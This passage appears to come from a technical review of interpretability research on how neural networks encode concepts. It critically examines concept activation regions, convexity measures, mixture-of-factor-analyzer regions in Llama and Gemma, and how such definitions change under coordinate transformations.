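equally variable coordinates. Suppose that 10 of the 4,096 coordinates have a standard deviation of 10 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1. The effective dimension is then about 250. Distances vary about four times as much, in relative terms, as they would with 4,096 equal coordinates, but they are dominated by whatever those few large coordinates represent. If the concept lies in one of the small coordinates, its neighbours may still be uninformative.

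## What have tests of region definitions found in trained networks?

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested their definition by measuring the accuracy of kernel classifiers on held-out examples. Accuracy doesn't show whether a boundary avoids dense areas, so their experiments test the requirement on counts but not smoothness.

### Digits, heartbeats and birds

They studied three networks:

| Data | Network's task | Concepts | Numbers in last hidden layer |
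|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Name the digit | 4 shapes, such as "loop" | 5 |
| Heartbeat recordings | Normal or abnormal | 4 medical types, such as "fusion beat" | 32 |
| Photographs of birds | Name one of 200 species | 112 visual traits, such as wing colour | 2,048 |

For each concept, they took 200 positive and 200 negative examples from the network's training data and fitted two classifiers at each of several layers. One was a support vector classifier with a Gaussian kernel, which defines a concept activation region. The other was linear, and its weights give a concept activation vector. They scored both on a balanced set of 100 examples from the test data. For the digits and heartbeats, they repeated this ten times with new examples.

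The kernel classifier was substantially more accurate than the linear one, especially in the deepest layers. In the last hidden layer of the bird network, an Inception-v3, its accuracy averaged 93%, and tuning the kernel separately for each concept didn't improve on that. In two earlier layers, accuracy on some bird concepts was no better than it would be with shuffled labels. In a repeat of the bird experiment on the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, the kernel classifier scored 89% and the linear one 87%, each plus or minus a point.

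Crabbé and van der Schaar explain the pattern by Cover's theorem, since early layers are wide, which makes linear separation easy, and later layers are narrower. This explanation fits the digits well, because their network passes ten digits through a layer of only five numbers. If each digit formed a tight cluster there, in general position, a hyperplane could produce 381 of the 511 ways to split the digits into two groups, while a suitable kernel could produce them all. In nine or more dimensions, a hyperplane could also produce all 511. The narrow layer therefore limits the linear classifier in a way that a more typical layer wouldn't.

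The explanation doesn't fit the bird results. In 2,048 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate 400 training examples in general position however they are labelled, so the linear classifier must have done worse on new photographs for some other reason. The fitting procedure may be responsible, since the region came from a support vector classifier and the linear classifier came from stochastic gradient descent with its own settings. A support vector classifier with a linear kernel would have made the comparison fairer, because only the shape of the boundary would have differed. The two-point gap in ResNet-50, whose last hidden layer is just as wide, suggests that curved boundaries don't always help much.

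The choice of concepts matters more. Crabbé and van der Schaar picked concepts because they could link them unambiguously to the network's classes. For the digits, "loop" means 0, 2, 6, 8 or 9, however a person drew the digit. "Vertical line" means 1, 4 or 7, and "curvature" means all the others, so those two concepts are the same split with the labels swapped. A network that keeps the ten digits in separate clusters is bound to pass on all four concepts, and would pass just as easily on meaningless groupings of digits.

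The heartbeat network is a better test because its training labels only distinguished normal beats from abnormal ones, and so did not require it to separate the types of abnormal beat.

### Matching concepts to classes

A second experiment used the regions to describe whole classes. The *TCAR score* of a class for a concept is the share of the class's examples whose activations fall inside the concept's region. The older *TCAV score*, from Kim and colleagues, is the share of the class's examples for which a small move along the concept activation vector would make the class more probable. Crabbé and van der Schaar computed both scores in the last hidden layer, and correlated them with the true share of each class that has the concept:

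| Data | Pairs of class and concept | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 40 | 1.00 | .60 |
| Heartbeats | 8 | .99 | .74 |
| Birds | 22,400 | .86 | .52 |

For example, TCAV scores associated American crows with yellow wings and did not associate the digit 2 with curvature. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that these networks learned the concepts as intended, despite these scores.

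But the comparison favours TCAR by design, because it scores the methods on how well they match how common a concept is within a class. TCAR estimates that quantity, while TCAV measures how the output responds to the concept. Suppose half the birds of a species have white breasts, and more white would raise the network's confidence in that species for every bird, white-breasted or not. TCAV would then be 1 and TCAR about 0.5, and both values would be correct.

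The correlation can also be high when a region makes errors. If a region misclassified 10% of positive examples and 10% of negative ones, a class in which a share $p$ has the concept would get a TCAR of $0.1+0.8p$. That score is wrong for nearly every class, yet it correlates perfectly with $p$. The heartbeat results also cover only eight pairs of class and concept. I therefore think the table gives good reason not to treat TCAV as a measure of how common a concept is, but only weak evidence about the shape of concepts in latent space.

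In a harder test of the bird network, Crabbé and van der Schaar cut the birds out of the test photographs and pasted them onto random scenes. The correlation for TCAR fell only from .86 to .82, so the regions can't have depended mainly on the backgrounds. For the digits, they altered every test image slightly to disrupt the network as much as possible, and the correlation fell from .99 to .90.

They also used the gradient of the concept density to find which parts of each input mattered for a concept. The results correlated only weakly with what mattered for the network's prediction (below .25 in absolute value), but similar concepts had similar results. For example, the correlation between "loop" and "curvature" was .71.

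### Film reviews and prostate cancer

An appendix extends the method to text, using a small convolutional network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The concept is "contains a positive adjective". Crabbé and van der Schaar collected 90 sentences with such adjectives and took 90 without them at random from a collection of poetry. The kernel classifier was 87% accurate on 60 held-out sentences.

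With so few sentences, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 93%. A bigger problem is that all the negative examples are verse. Unless the positive sentences were verse too, a classifier could score well by recognising poetry, without detecting adjectives. The paper describes this as a toy experiment and leaves large language models to future work.

Crabbé and van der Schaar's main case study uses records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer and a network that predicts which of them will die of it. Doctors sort these cancers into five grades, but the network never received the grade. For each grade, a classifier fitted to 250 positive and 250 negative examples identified it from the last hidden layer with 90 to 100% accuracy. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the network learned the grading system on its own.

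Two details weaken that conclusion. First, the classifiers had a linear kernel, so the study shows that a linear function can recover the grades, which is not evidence for curved or scattered regions. Second, the network received the two Gleason scores that determine the grade. For instance, a primary score of 3 and a secondary score of 4 make grade 2, and the reverse makes grade 3. A classifier could therefore recover the grades from a layer that merely preserved its inputs. To show that training produced the encoding, the study would have needed to run the same classifiers on the raw inputs or on an untrained network.

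### Convex regions

Crabbé and van der Schaar allow a region to have any shape and any number of pieces. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed a stricter condition for human concepts. In his theory, people represent things as points in a space of qualities such as colour, weight and size, and natural concepts are *convex* regions of that space. Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016), in *Spaces in the Brain*, give colours, tastes and vowels as examples, and argue that convexity makes categories easier to learn and communicate.

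A region is convex if it contains everything between any two of its points. Gärdenfors, Jost and Warglien (2018), in *From Actions to Effects*, define "between" by distance, so that $z$ lies between $x$ and $y$ if

$$d(x,y)=d(x,z)+d(z,y)$$

With ordinary distance, the points between $x$ and $y$ form a straight line. In a network of links, they are the points on a shortest path.

*The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning* connects convexity to prototype theory, which starts from the observation that people find some members of a category more typical than others, such as robins among birds. Suppose each category has a prototype, and each thing belongs to the category with the nearest one. A point $x$ is nearer to prototype $p_i$ than to $p_j$ exactly when

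$$2x\cdot(p_j-p_i)<\lVert p_j\rVert^2-\lVert p_i\rVert^2$$

The left side changes at a constant rate along a straight line, so if the inequality holds at both ends of a line segment, it holds everywhere between them. The category is therefore convex.

This condition is stricter if the concept's absence must also have a convex region. It then amounts to linear separability, because a hyperplane can always divide two convex regions that don't overlap. If only the concept's own region must be convex, more concepts qualify. In the four clusters of animals, the diagonal strip where $h_1$ and $h_2$ differ by less than 1 is convex, and it contains all the tigers and zebras but no lions or cows. So stripes have a convex region even though no line separates the striped animals from the others.

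### Measuring convexity in networks

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, measured convexity in five kinds of network. For each, they compared a version trained without labels with one fine-tuned to name classes. They used two scores:

- *Euclidean convexity*: take two inputs that the network assigns to the same class, and place ten evenly spaced points on the line between their activations. Run each point through the remaining layers, and count the share that the network assigns to that class.
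- *Graph convexity*: link every activation to its ten nearest neighbours. Find the shortest path through the links between two members of a class, and count the share of intermediate points that belong to the class. The score is 1 if the two are direct neighbours and 0 if no path connects them.

The four clusters show how much the scores can differ. The classifier from the earlier example gives each animal a score based on the centre of its cluster. On the line from a tiger at (1.1, 0.9) to a zebra at (−0.9, −1.1), the classifier labels a tenth of the length "lion", so Euclidean convexity for "striped" would be about 90% for this pair. Graph convexity would be zero, because no links join two tight clusters that are far apart.

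Tětková and colleagues took the labels from the network's own predictions, or from a linear layer trained on top if the network had no classes yet. This guarantees a Euclidean convexity of 100% in the last layer, because the class scores there are linear functions and the argument about prototypes applies to them as well. Only the results for earlier layers and for graph convexity could have come out differently.

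In all the networks, both kinds of convexity were well above the levels for random labels, and fine-tuning generally increased both. In a network for images of blood cells, graph convexity was 78.4% before fine-tuning and 98.9% after, compared with about 13% for random labels.

They also tested whether convexity predicts learning. Across classes, the correlation between convexity before fine-tuning and recall afterwards (the share of a class's members that the network recognises) was 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity. The supplement to the 2025 journal version breaks the relationship down by type of data:

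| Data | Classes | Graph convexity with random labels | Variation in later recall explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 0.1% | 7% |
| Wrist movements | 4 | 25% | 69% |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 9% | 1% |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 5% | 12% |
| Blood cells | 8 | 13% | 18% |

The 69% figure comes from fitting a line to four points. The photographs, with 1,000 classes, give the most reliable estimate, and there convexity explains only 7% of the variation. More convex regions tend to go with better learning, but convexity would be a poor way to predict how well a network will learn any particular class. Jensen (2025), in *Peeking inside AI brains*, a university announcement, states the result more strongly, saying that the more convex the regions, the better the model will learn a task.

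Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues found that convexity in image models also correlates with how closely the models match human behaviour (*Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, 2025).

Graph convexity addresses one weakness of the smoothness definition, which accepts every grouping of well-separated clusters. Suppose the ten digits form ten clusters of equal size with no links between them. Each digit scores 100%. The group 2, 4 and 6 scores about 33%, because two random members come from the same cluster a third of the time. But "even" scores about 20% for the same reason. The measure favours concepts that form one connected piece, so it gives low scores to sensible groupings of separate clusters as well as arbitrary ones.

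### Regions without labels

The studies so far started from a concept and looked for its region. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, worked the other way round: they divided a language model's latent space into regions and then looked for what each one meant. They used a *mixture of factor analyzers*, a statistical model that treats every activation as coming from one of $K$ regions:

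$$h=\mu_k+W_kz+\epsilon$$

The *centroid* $\mu_k$ is the centre of region $k$. The columns of $W_k$ are a few directions in which activations vary within that region, the vector $z$ gives the distance along each, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Unlike a concept direction, each direction in $W_k$ applies only inside its own region. Fitting the model means choosing the centroids, directions, noise level and size of each region to make the observed activations as probable as possible.

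Regions can overlap, so an activation belongs to each one with some probability:

$$P(k\mid h)=\frac{\pi_k\,p(h\mid k)}{\sum_j\pi_j\,p(h\mid j)}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of all activations that come from region $k$, and $p(h\mid k)$ is that region's density at $h$.

Shafran and colleagues fitted twelve such mixtures to activations from two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using 100 million activations per mixture. The mixtures had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions per region. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", and others covered a broad theme such as film genres. Moving an activation towards the centroid of the film region made words like "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely. Moving it along the region's directions favoured narrower groups of words, such as "detective" and "espionage".

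A theme often spread over several regions. For each of 670 regions, a language model judged how many of the three nearest regions shared its theme. At least one did for 61% of the regions, all three did for 20%, and the average share was about 39%. That seems high given that there are thousands of regions, though a comparison with randomly chosen regions would make it easier to judge.

A mixture can divide a continuous cloud as readily as separate clusters, and the researcher chooses the number of regions, so these mixtures don't show that latent space has natural regions with gaps between them. Increasing the number of regions mostly produced narrower ones in Gemma, but in Llama most regions remained broad even with 32,000.

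### Do the regions matter to the model?

Shafran and colleagues tested their regions on two tasks in which a researcher replaces part of an activation and checks whether the model's answer changes as intended. RAVEL concerns an entity's continent, country or language, and MCQA concerns the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The regions came from unlabelled data, but a procedure trained on labelled examples selected which centroids and directions to replace.

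The table gives accuracy in percent for five ways of dividing the activation. PCA uses the directions of greatest variation, and SAE is a sparse autoencoder. DBM and DAS are supervised. DBM selects from the activation's existing coordinates, and DAS learns a new subspace for each task.

| Model | Task | PCA | SAE | Regions | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
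| Gemma | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma | MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama | MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The regions scored higher than the sparse autoencoders on all eight tasks and higher than DBM on five. DAS scored higher than the regions on six, and its lead was more than 20 points on multiple-choice questions in Llama.

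A further test on Gemma separates the role of the regions from that of the directions inside them. When the procedure could replace only centroids, accuracy stayed at 86% for continents, 64% for languages and 59% for countries, but fell from 80% to 39% for multiple-choice questions. So an activation's region captures as much about the continent as the full mixture does, while the position of the right answer depends on where the activation lies within its region. A definition based only on region membership would miss information about the answer's position.

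In a steering test, they gave the models the opening "I think that" and moved the activation part of the way to a centroid $\mu$:

$$h'=(1-\alpha)h+\alpha\mu$$

A language model then scored the continuations for fluency and how well they matched the region's theme. In Gemma, the centroids' median score was about twice that of the sparse autoencoders. In Llama it was about a third higher, except at layer 8, where the results were weaker. Writing the theme into the prompt and ReFT-r1, which learns steering vectors from labelled examples, both worked better than any of the unsupervised methods. But the centroids usually did better than a simpler supervised method, which steers along the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the theme.

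Each method steered towards themes taken from descriptions of its own features, so the themes differed, and some of the gap may reflect which ones are easier to write about. Moving towards a centroid also erases part of the original activation. There is little to erase after three words, but the loss could matter more in the middle of a long document.

### How much do regions overlap?

Each concept can have its own region, and those of different concepts may overlap. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* measures how much they do in the image generator Stable Diffusion. It defines a concept's region as the set of activations from all prompts that produce a picture of the concept, and then widens the region by a radius $\rho$ in every direction. The *entanglement coefficient* is the share of the region's volume that other concepts' regions also cover:

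$$\kappa=\frac{\text{volume shared with other concepts}}{\text{volume of the concept's region}}$$

Nobody can calculate such volumes directly in high dimensions, so the paper estimates $\kappa$ as the share of a concept's sampled activations that lie within $\rho$ of at least one activation from a neighbouring concept. It sets $\rho$ to the median distance between pairs of the concept's own activations.

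The estimated overlap is 0.89 for "dog", whose neighbours include "puppy" and "labrador", and 0.81 for "horse", whose neighbours include "mare" and "donkey". The estimates for "bear" and "cat" are 0.82 and 0.77. The estimate for "castle" is only 0.27, although the paper found six neighbours for it, including "palace".

Much of this overlap is expected, since a labrador is a dog and a mare is a horse. For "horse", the neighbour "mare" alone gives an overlap of 0.78. Adding "pony" raises it to 0.81, and adding five more neighbours doesn't change it. The smoothness definition allows a region for mares inside the region for horses, because it divides the space separately for each concept. Overlap between horses and donkeys would be more of a problem, but the estimate doesn't separate the two kinds of overlap.

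A high overlap doesn't imply that a classifier would confuse the concepts, either. A flat boundary almost perfectly separates the previous section's two clouds of points in 4,096 dimensions. But points in different clouds are barely farther apart than points in the same cloud, so with 500 points in each, nearly every point has some point from the other cloud within the median distance, and the estimated overlap is close to 1. Real activations are less extreme, as the low figure for "castle" shows, but the estimate depends heavily on the radius.

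The paper uses overlap to explain why it is hard to make an image generator forget a concept. Suppose that after the change, no prompt produces the concept with a probability above $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that moving an activation by one unit changes that probability by at most $L$. Under these and some further assumptions, the average shift $\gamma$ in the activations for other concepts satisfies

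$$\gamma\ge\frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

More overlap therefore means more unavoidable damage, and the experiments fit this pattern. STEREO, which erases concepts very thoroughly, scored 32 out of 100 for preserving the neighbours of "castle" but only 2 for those of "dog".

### Tokens that don't show their concept

The region definition also assumes that most positive examples differ from most negative ones. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, found that this assumption often fails for individual tokens. They studied models that process text, images or both, where an image token represents a small patch of the picture. People had labelled which tokens belonged to a concept, such as the patches that show a car. The researchers scored every token by the dot product of its activation with a vector for the concept.

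In a dataset of everyday scenes and materials, one test measured the share of a concept's tokens that scored higher than 98% of the tokens from images without the concept. This share grew with depth, but even at the best layer it averaged only about 40%.

Suppose we use that threshold to define a region, and we have 100 positive and 100 negative tokens. The region contains 40 positive tokens and 2 negative ones, which easily meets the requirement that positives predominate inside. The other 60 positive tokens and 98 negative ones fall outside, so negatives barely predominate there. A lower threshold would bring more positive tokens inside, but also more negative ones.

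Goldberg and colleagues trace the pattern to attention heads that respond to a concept and also write it back into the activation. In a simplified model of such a head, a token with score $s_i$ gets the new score

$$s_i'=s_i+\lambda\sum_j a_{ij}s_j$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the head and the attention weight $a_{ij}$ is proportional to $e^{\gamma s_is_j}$. Tokens with high scores therefore attend most to other tokens with high scores. Take 100 tokens, with one score of 2, one of 1 and the rest 0, and set $\lambda=\gamma=1$. The new scores are about 2.73, 1.16 and 0.03. The gap between the top two tokens has grown by 57%, and the gap below them by only 13%. Repeated over several layers, this pulls a few tokens far ahead while most stay close to the background.

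Most images that contain a concept have at least one token above the 98% threshold. Goldberg and colleagues used only the highest-scoring tokens to decide whether an image or text contained a concept. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, this gave an F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, of 0.83, compared with 0.67 when they averaged all the tokens. So a concept that is hard to detect in a typical token can be much easier to detect in the whole image.

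All these scores measure position along a single vector, so a curved region might capture more of the concept's tokens. Some tokens may also contain little evidence of the concept. For example, a patch from the middle of a car door belongs to the car, but by itself it may look like any other painted surface.

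## Does the answer change when the coordinates change?

Distances between activations depend on the units of each coordinate, and it is often possible to change those units without changing what the network computes. Let $T$ be any invertible transformation of the latent space. Then

$$f=l\circ g=(l\circ T^{-1})\circ(T\circ g)$$

The new first half of the network produces $T(h)$ instead of $h$, and the new second half begins by applying $T^{-1}$, so every input gets the same output as before. If a concept counts as encoded in $h$ but not in $T(h)$, then "encoded" describes the chosen coordinates and not the function the network computes.

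### The four parts of a claim

Yao, Li and Liu, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, want anyone who makes a claim about representations to specify four things:

- **The equivalence group:** the transformations that count as mere changes of description.
- **The object:** the thing a researcher extracts from the activations, such as a vector, a plane or a region, and how each transformation changes it.
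- **The procedure:** how the researcher extracts it, for example by subtracting class means or fitting a probe.
- **The claim:** the statement about the object, for example that two directions are perpendicular.

Write $F$ for the procedure, $m$ for the object and $P$ for the claim. For every transformation $T$ in the group, two conditions must hold:

$$F(T\cdot h)=T\cdot F(h),\qquad P(T\cdot m)=P(m)$$

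A procedure is equivariant if transforming the activations and then running the procedure gives the same object as running it and then transforming the result. A claim is invariant if it is true after the transformation if and only if it was true before.

The main candidates for the group all have the form $h'=Ah+t$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and $t$ is a fixed shift:

| Group | Matrix $A$ | What stays the same |
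|---|---|---|
| Isometries | A rotation or reflection | Distances and lengths |
| Similarities | A rotation or reflection, times one positive number | Angles, ratios of distances, nearest neighbours |
| Affine maps | Any invertible matrix | Straight lines, parallel lines, dimensions of subspaces |

Every isometry is a similarity, and every similarity is an affine map. Fewer quantities stay unchanged under a larger group of maps, so a claim that holds under all affine maps is stronger than one that holds only under isometries.

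A researcher isn't entirely free to pick a small group of transformations. If a change to the weights transforms the activations but leaves the network's function the same, a claim about that function must remain true under the transformation. Which changes are possible depends on where in the network the researcher reads the activations. In a language model, an attention head compares a "query" vector from one token with "key" vectors from others by taking dot products. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix and every key by the inverse of its transpose leaves the dot products unchanged but can change the angle between two keys. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, discards keys according to the cosines between them, so, as Yao, Li and Liu point out, it could discard different tokens in two versions of a model that compute the same function. Many models also rotate queries and keys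 to mark each token's position, which restricts the possible changes but still doesn't make the angles meaningful. None of these changes affects the residual stream, so they are no reason to distrust angles there.

### Displacements and probe weights

A step from one activation to another and the weights of a linear probe are both lists of $d$ numbers, so it is tempting to treat them as the same kind of thing. They respond differently to a change of coordinates. If $h'=Ah+t$, the shift $t$ cancels when we subtract two activations, so a displacement $v$ becomes

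$$v'=Av$$

A probe's weights have to change in the opposite way to give every input the same score. Since $w\cdot h=(A^{-\top}w)\cdot(Ah)$, they become

$$w'=A^{-\top}w$$

where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse of the transpose of $A$, and the probe's constant absorbs the shift.

Suppose that the displacement $v$ and the probe's weights $w$ are both (1, 1), and $A$ stretches the first axis tenfold and shrinks the second tenfold. The displacement becomes (10, 0.1) and the weights become (0.1, 10). The two vectors, which were identical, are now about 89 degrees apart, but the probe still gives the displacement a score of 2.

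Yao, Li and Liu prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule for turning weights into displacements that is consistent under all invertible linear maps is the one that turns everything into zero. For any weights $w$, some of these maps leave $w$ unchanged. A consistent rule's output must also stay unchanged under those maps, and only the zero vector does so under all of them. An inner product provides the missing conversion, which is why the causal inner product could turn a probe for gender into a steering vector. With an ordinary dot product, the converted vector is consistent only under isometries, though its direction is also consistent under similarities.

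Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, measured how much the difference matters in image classifiers. They added a concept to some of the images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin, and recorded the true displacement of the activations between each image with and without it. They then estimated the concept's direction from the weights of a linear classifier and, separately, from the difference between class means. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on all three datasets, the difference between means was closer to the true displacement, while the classifier's weights separated the examples better. Rescaling the activations before fitting brought the weights closer to the displacement, but not as close as the difference between means.

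This suggests using probe weights to read a concept and average displacements to add it. A probe's accuracy isn't evidence that its weights are a good steering vector.

### Where each definition belongs

The table shows the largest of these groups that each version of "encoded" survives:

| Definition or measure | Survives |
|---|---|
| Mutual information | Every invertible map, including curved ones |
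| Linear separability and linear decodability | Affine maps |
| Usable information, if the family contains all linear probes | Affine maps |
| Steps that are exactly parallel | Affine maps |
| Cosines between steps | Similarities |
| Share of nearest-neighbour links that join opposite labels | Similarities |
| Concept density with a fixed Gaussian kernel | Isometries |
| Probabilistic Lipschitz curve | Isometries |

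Directions appear twice because a perfect direction is more robust than an approximate one. If every step is a positive multiple of $v$, every step after an affine map is a positive multiple of $Av$. But in the four clusters of animals, the steps for "cat" were (2, 2) and (2, −2), with a cosine of 0. The same stretch turns them into (20, 0.2) and (20, −0.2), with a cosine of 0.9998. Someone who measured only the cosine would conclude that the concept had gained a nearly perfect common direction.

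Regions don't have to depend on distance either. Rigollet's version of the cluster assumption defines them as the connected pieces of the space where the density of activations exceeds a threshold. An affine map multiplies the density by the same factor everywhere. If the threshold is set to include a fixed share of activations, for example 99%, the map carries each piece to a matching piece with the same labels. So the definition of a smooth region can be invariant under all affine maps, even though the kernel that researchers use to find such regions is not.

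For the last layer of a language model, there is a good argument that the affine group is the right one. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider two models that give identical scores to every possible next word. If their last layers have the same width, and the activations and the final weights use every dimension, then an invertible affine map converts one model's activations into the other's. Earlier layers may allow different transformations.

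### Why isometries leave concept regions unchanged

Crabbé and van der Schaar proved that their regions survive isometries if the kernel is *radial*, meaning that it depends only on the distance between two activations:

$$\kappa(h_1,h_2)=\chi(\lVert h_1-h_2\rVert)$$

Let $\tau$ be an invertible isometry, and replace $g$ by $\tau\circ g$ and $l$ by $l\circ\tau^{-1}$. Each input keeps the same concept density, because the density is an average of Gaussian kernel values, which depend only on distances, and $\tau$ preserves distances.

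The proof for the support vector classifier takes three steps:

1. Every kernel value stays the same, for the same reason.
2. The classifier's weights $\alpha_n$ and $\alpha'_n$ maximize an expression in which the activations appear only through kernel values, and the constraints on the weights don't involve the activations at all. The transformed problem is therefore the same problem, with the same solution.
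3. A formula gives the constant $\beta$ in terms of those weights and kernel values, so $\beta$ stays the same too.

Every input therefore stays on the same side of the boundary, and TCAR scores don't change. Crabbé and van der Schaar believed this was the first such analysis for concept-based explanations.

The theorem assumes a fixed kernel, but the experiments used the default settings of the software library scikit-learn, which choose the kernel's width from the data. The default $\gamma^2$ is 1 divided by the product of the number of dimensions and the variance of all the coordinates pooled together. Adding 2 to the first coordinate of every animal in the four clusters is an isometry, yet it halves $\gamma^2$ because the two coordinates no longer have the same mean. Centring each coordinate first would keep $\gamma^2$ the same under both shifts and rotations.

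### Stretching a ReLU layer

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, identified the invertible linear maps that can be applied before a ReLU with the same effect as applying some invertible linear map after it. The only such maps reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. Most isometries, including general rotations, don't do this, so they are the wrong transformations for a ReLU network.

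Researchers tested the effect of changing coordinates in a small image classifier by transforming one layer, freezing everything up to that point and retraining the later layers. The network lost much less accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling of the coordinates than after a random rotation.

Because $\text{ReLU}(sz)=s\,\text{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $s$, we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $s$ and divide its outgoing weights by $s$ without changing the network's function. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) notes that this rescaling had already undermined some measures of how flat the loss is around a network's trained weights.

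A ReLU neuron can't output a negative number, so to apply this to the four clusters, first add 2 to every coordinate. This shift changes no distances, and with $\gamma=1$ the concept density for stripes at the tigers is still 0.48. Now rescale the first neuron by 10 and the second by 1/10:

| Animal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (3, 3) | (30, 0.3) |
| Zebra | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
| Lion | (3, 1) | (30, 0.1) |
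| Cow | (1, 3) | (10, 0.3) |

The network's score for "tiger" was $h_1+h_2-4$ and is now $h_1/10+10h_2-4$, which is still 2 for a tiger. But lions are now only 0.2 away from tigers, with a closeness of $e^{-0.04}=0.96$, while zebras and cows are about 20 away, with a closeness of practically zero. The density at the tigers is therefore

$$\rho\approx\frac{1}{2}-\frac{0.96}{2}=0.02$$

The sign is still correct, but only because the groups are equally large. If 60% of the positive examples are tigers and 40% are zebras, the density at the zebras falls from 0.38 to −0.08. The sign of $\rho$ then puts every zebra outside the region for stripes, although the network classifies every photograph as before. Scikit-learn's automatic kernel width compensates when all coordinates stretch equally, but here it makes the kernel much wider, and with equal groups the density falls from 0.37 to 0.00005.

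The rescaling doesn't affect a linear readout if nothing penalizes large weights. The rule for "cat" changes from $h_1-2$ to $h_1/10-2$ and gives every animal the same score as before. A penalty on large weights can change the predictions. For example, the concept that separates tigers and cows from zebras and lions depends on the coordinate that shrank. Suppose a researcher fits a linear regression for this concept to labels of 1 and −1 by minimizing the mean squared error plus 0.1 times the squared length of the weights. Its predictions are 0.91 and −0.91 before the rescaling and 0.09 and −0.09 afterwards, because keeping the same predictions would take a weight ten times as large, which would increase the penalty.

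Adding neurons changes even more. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), Theiss, Saxe and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer, where neurons can be rescaled, duplicated or added without changing the output. They measure a layer's geometry by the dot products between its activations for every pair of inputs. Two networks that compute the same function can have nearly uncorrelated dot products. If the inputs have enough dimensions, a wide enough network can have dot products whose correlation with almost any chosen pattern is arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For 100 inputs, 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum are enough.

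Adding neurons can change even linear readability. Suppose we add a third neuron to the example with four clusters. It outputs 1 for zebras and 0 for the other animals, and its outgoing weights are zero. Stripes become linearly separable, as in the earlier example with a third coordinate, but the rest of the network receives nothing new.

### Whitening and other remedies

*Whitening* shifts and transforms the activations so that every direction has a variance of 1. With mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it computes

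$$\tilde h=\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\mu)$$

An affine map changes the covariance to $A\Sigma A^\top$. If we whiten after the map, the result is $R\tilde h$, where

$$R=(A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1/2}A\,\Sigma^{1/2}$$

Multiplying out gives $RR^\top=I$, so $R$ is a rotation or reflection. Whitening therefore reduces every affine map to an isometry, to which the theorem of Crabbé and van der Schaar applies. In the four clusters with equal numbers of each animal, whitening returns the stretched activations to the corners of the original square, so the density at the tigers is again 0.48.

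Whitening fails when there are too few examples. For instance, whitening 400 activations in general position from a 2,048-dimensional layer, using only the directions in which they vary, puts every pair the same distance apart. A radial kernel then gives every pair the same similarity, so the whitened activations provide no usable evidence about any concept. The covariance has to be estimated from many more activations than the layer has dimensions. These activations don't need labels, but the covariance matrix for a 4,096-dimensional layer has about 8.4 million separate entries to estimate.

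Whitening also amplifies noise. Suppose the layer with the four clusters has 100 more coordinates that contain only independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Before whitening, these coordinates add 0.02 to the average squared distance between two photographs. After whitening, they add 200, while the squared distance between the centres of neighbouring clusters is 4. Photographs of the same animal are then barely closer together than photographs of different animals.

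For ReLU layers, dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation is enough, because rescaling can only act on each neuron separately. This takes 4,096 estimates instead of 8.4 million. But a neuron that the rest of the network doesn't use still influences distances as much as any other. It may be better to multiply each coordinate by the length of its neuron's outgoing weight vector. The rescaling factor then cancels, and a neuron with no outgoing weights has no effect on distances. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) uses the same cancellation to rank neurons for removal. Rescaling can change a neuron's variance arbitrarily, but not its variance multiplied by the squared length of its outgoing weight vector.

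Theiss and colleagues propose choosing, among equivalent networks, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. If a neuron's incoming weights and constant have length $u$ and its outgoing weights have length $v$, rescaling by $s$ makes the neuron's contribution to this sum $s^2u^2+v^2/s^2$. The contribution is smallest when both rescaled lengths equal $\sqrt{uv}$, which fixes the scale. Under further conditions, the rule also removes neurons that contribute nothing and leaves only one possible pattern of dot products, whatever the network's width. Training often penalizes large weights, which pushes networks toward this minimum, but a trained network needn't reach it.

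Another option is to replace the kernel with a family of probes that affine maps leave unchanged. Lee and Kondor prove that if such a family has finitely many free coefficients and is closed under addition and scaling, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the first useful case, and quadratic probes are the next. In a test with the same structure as stripes, a linear probe scored 50.1% and a quadratic probe scored 100%. Affine changes of coordinates changed neither score.

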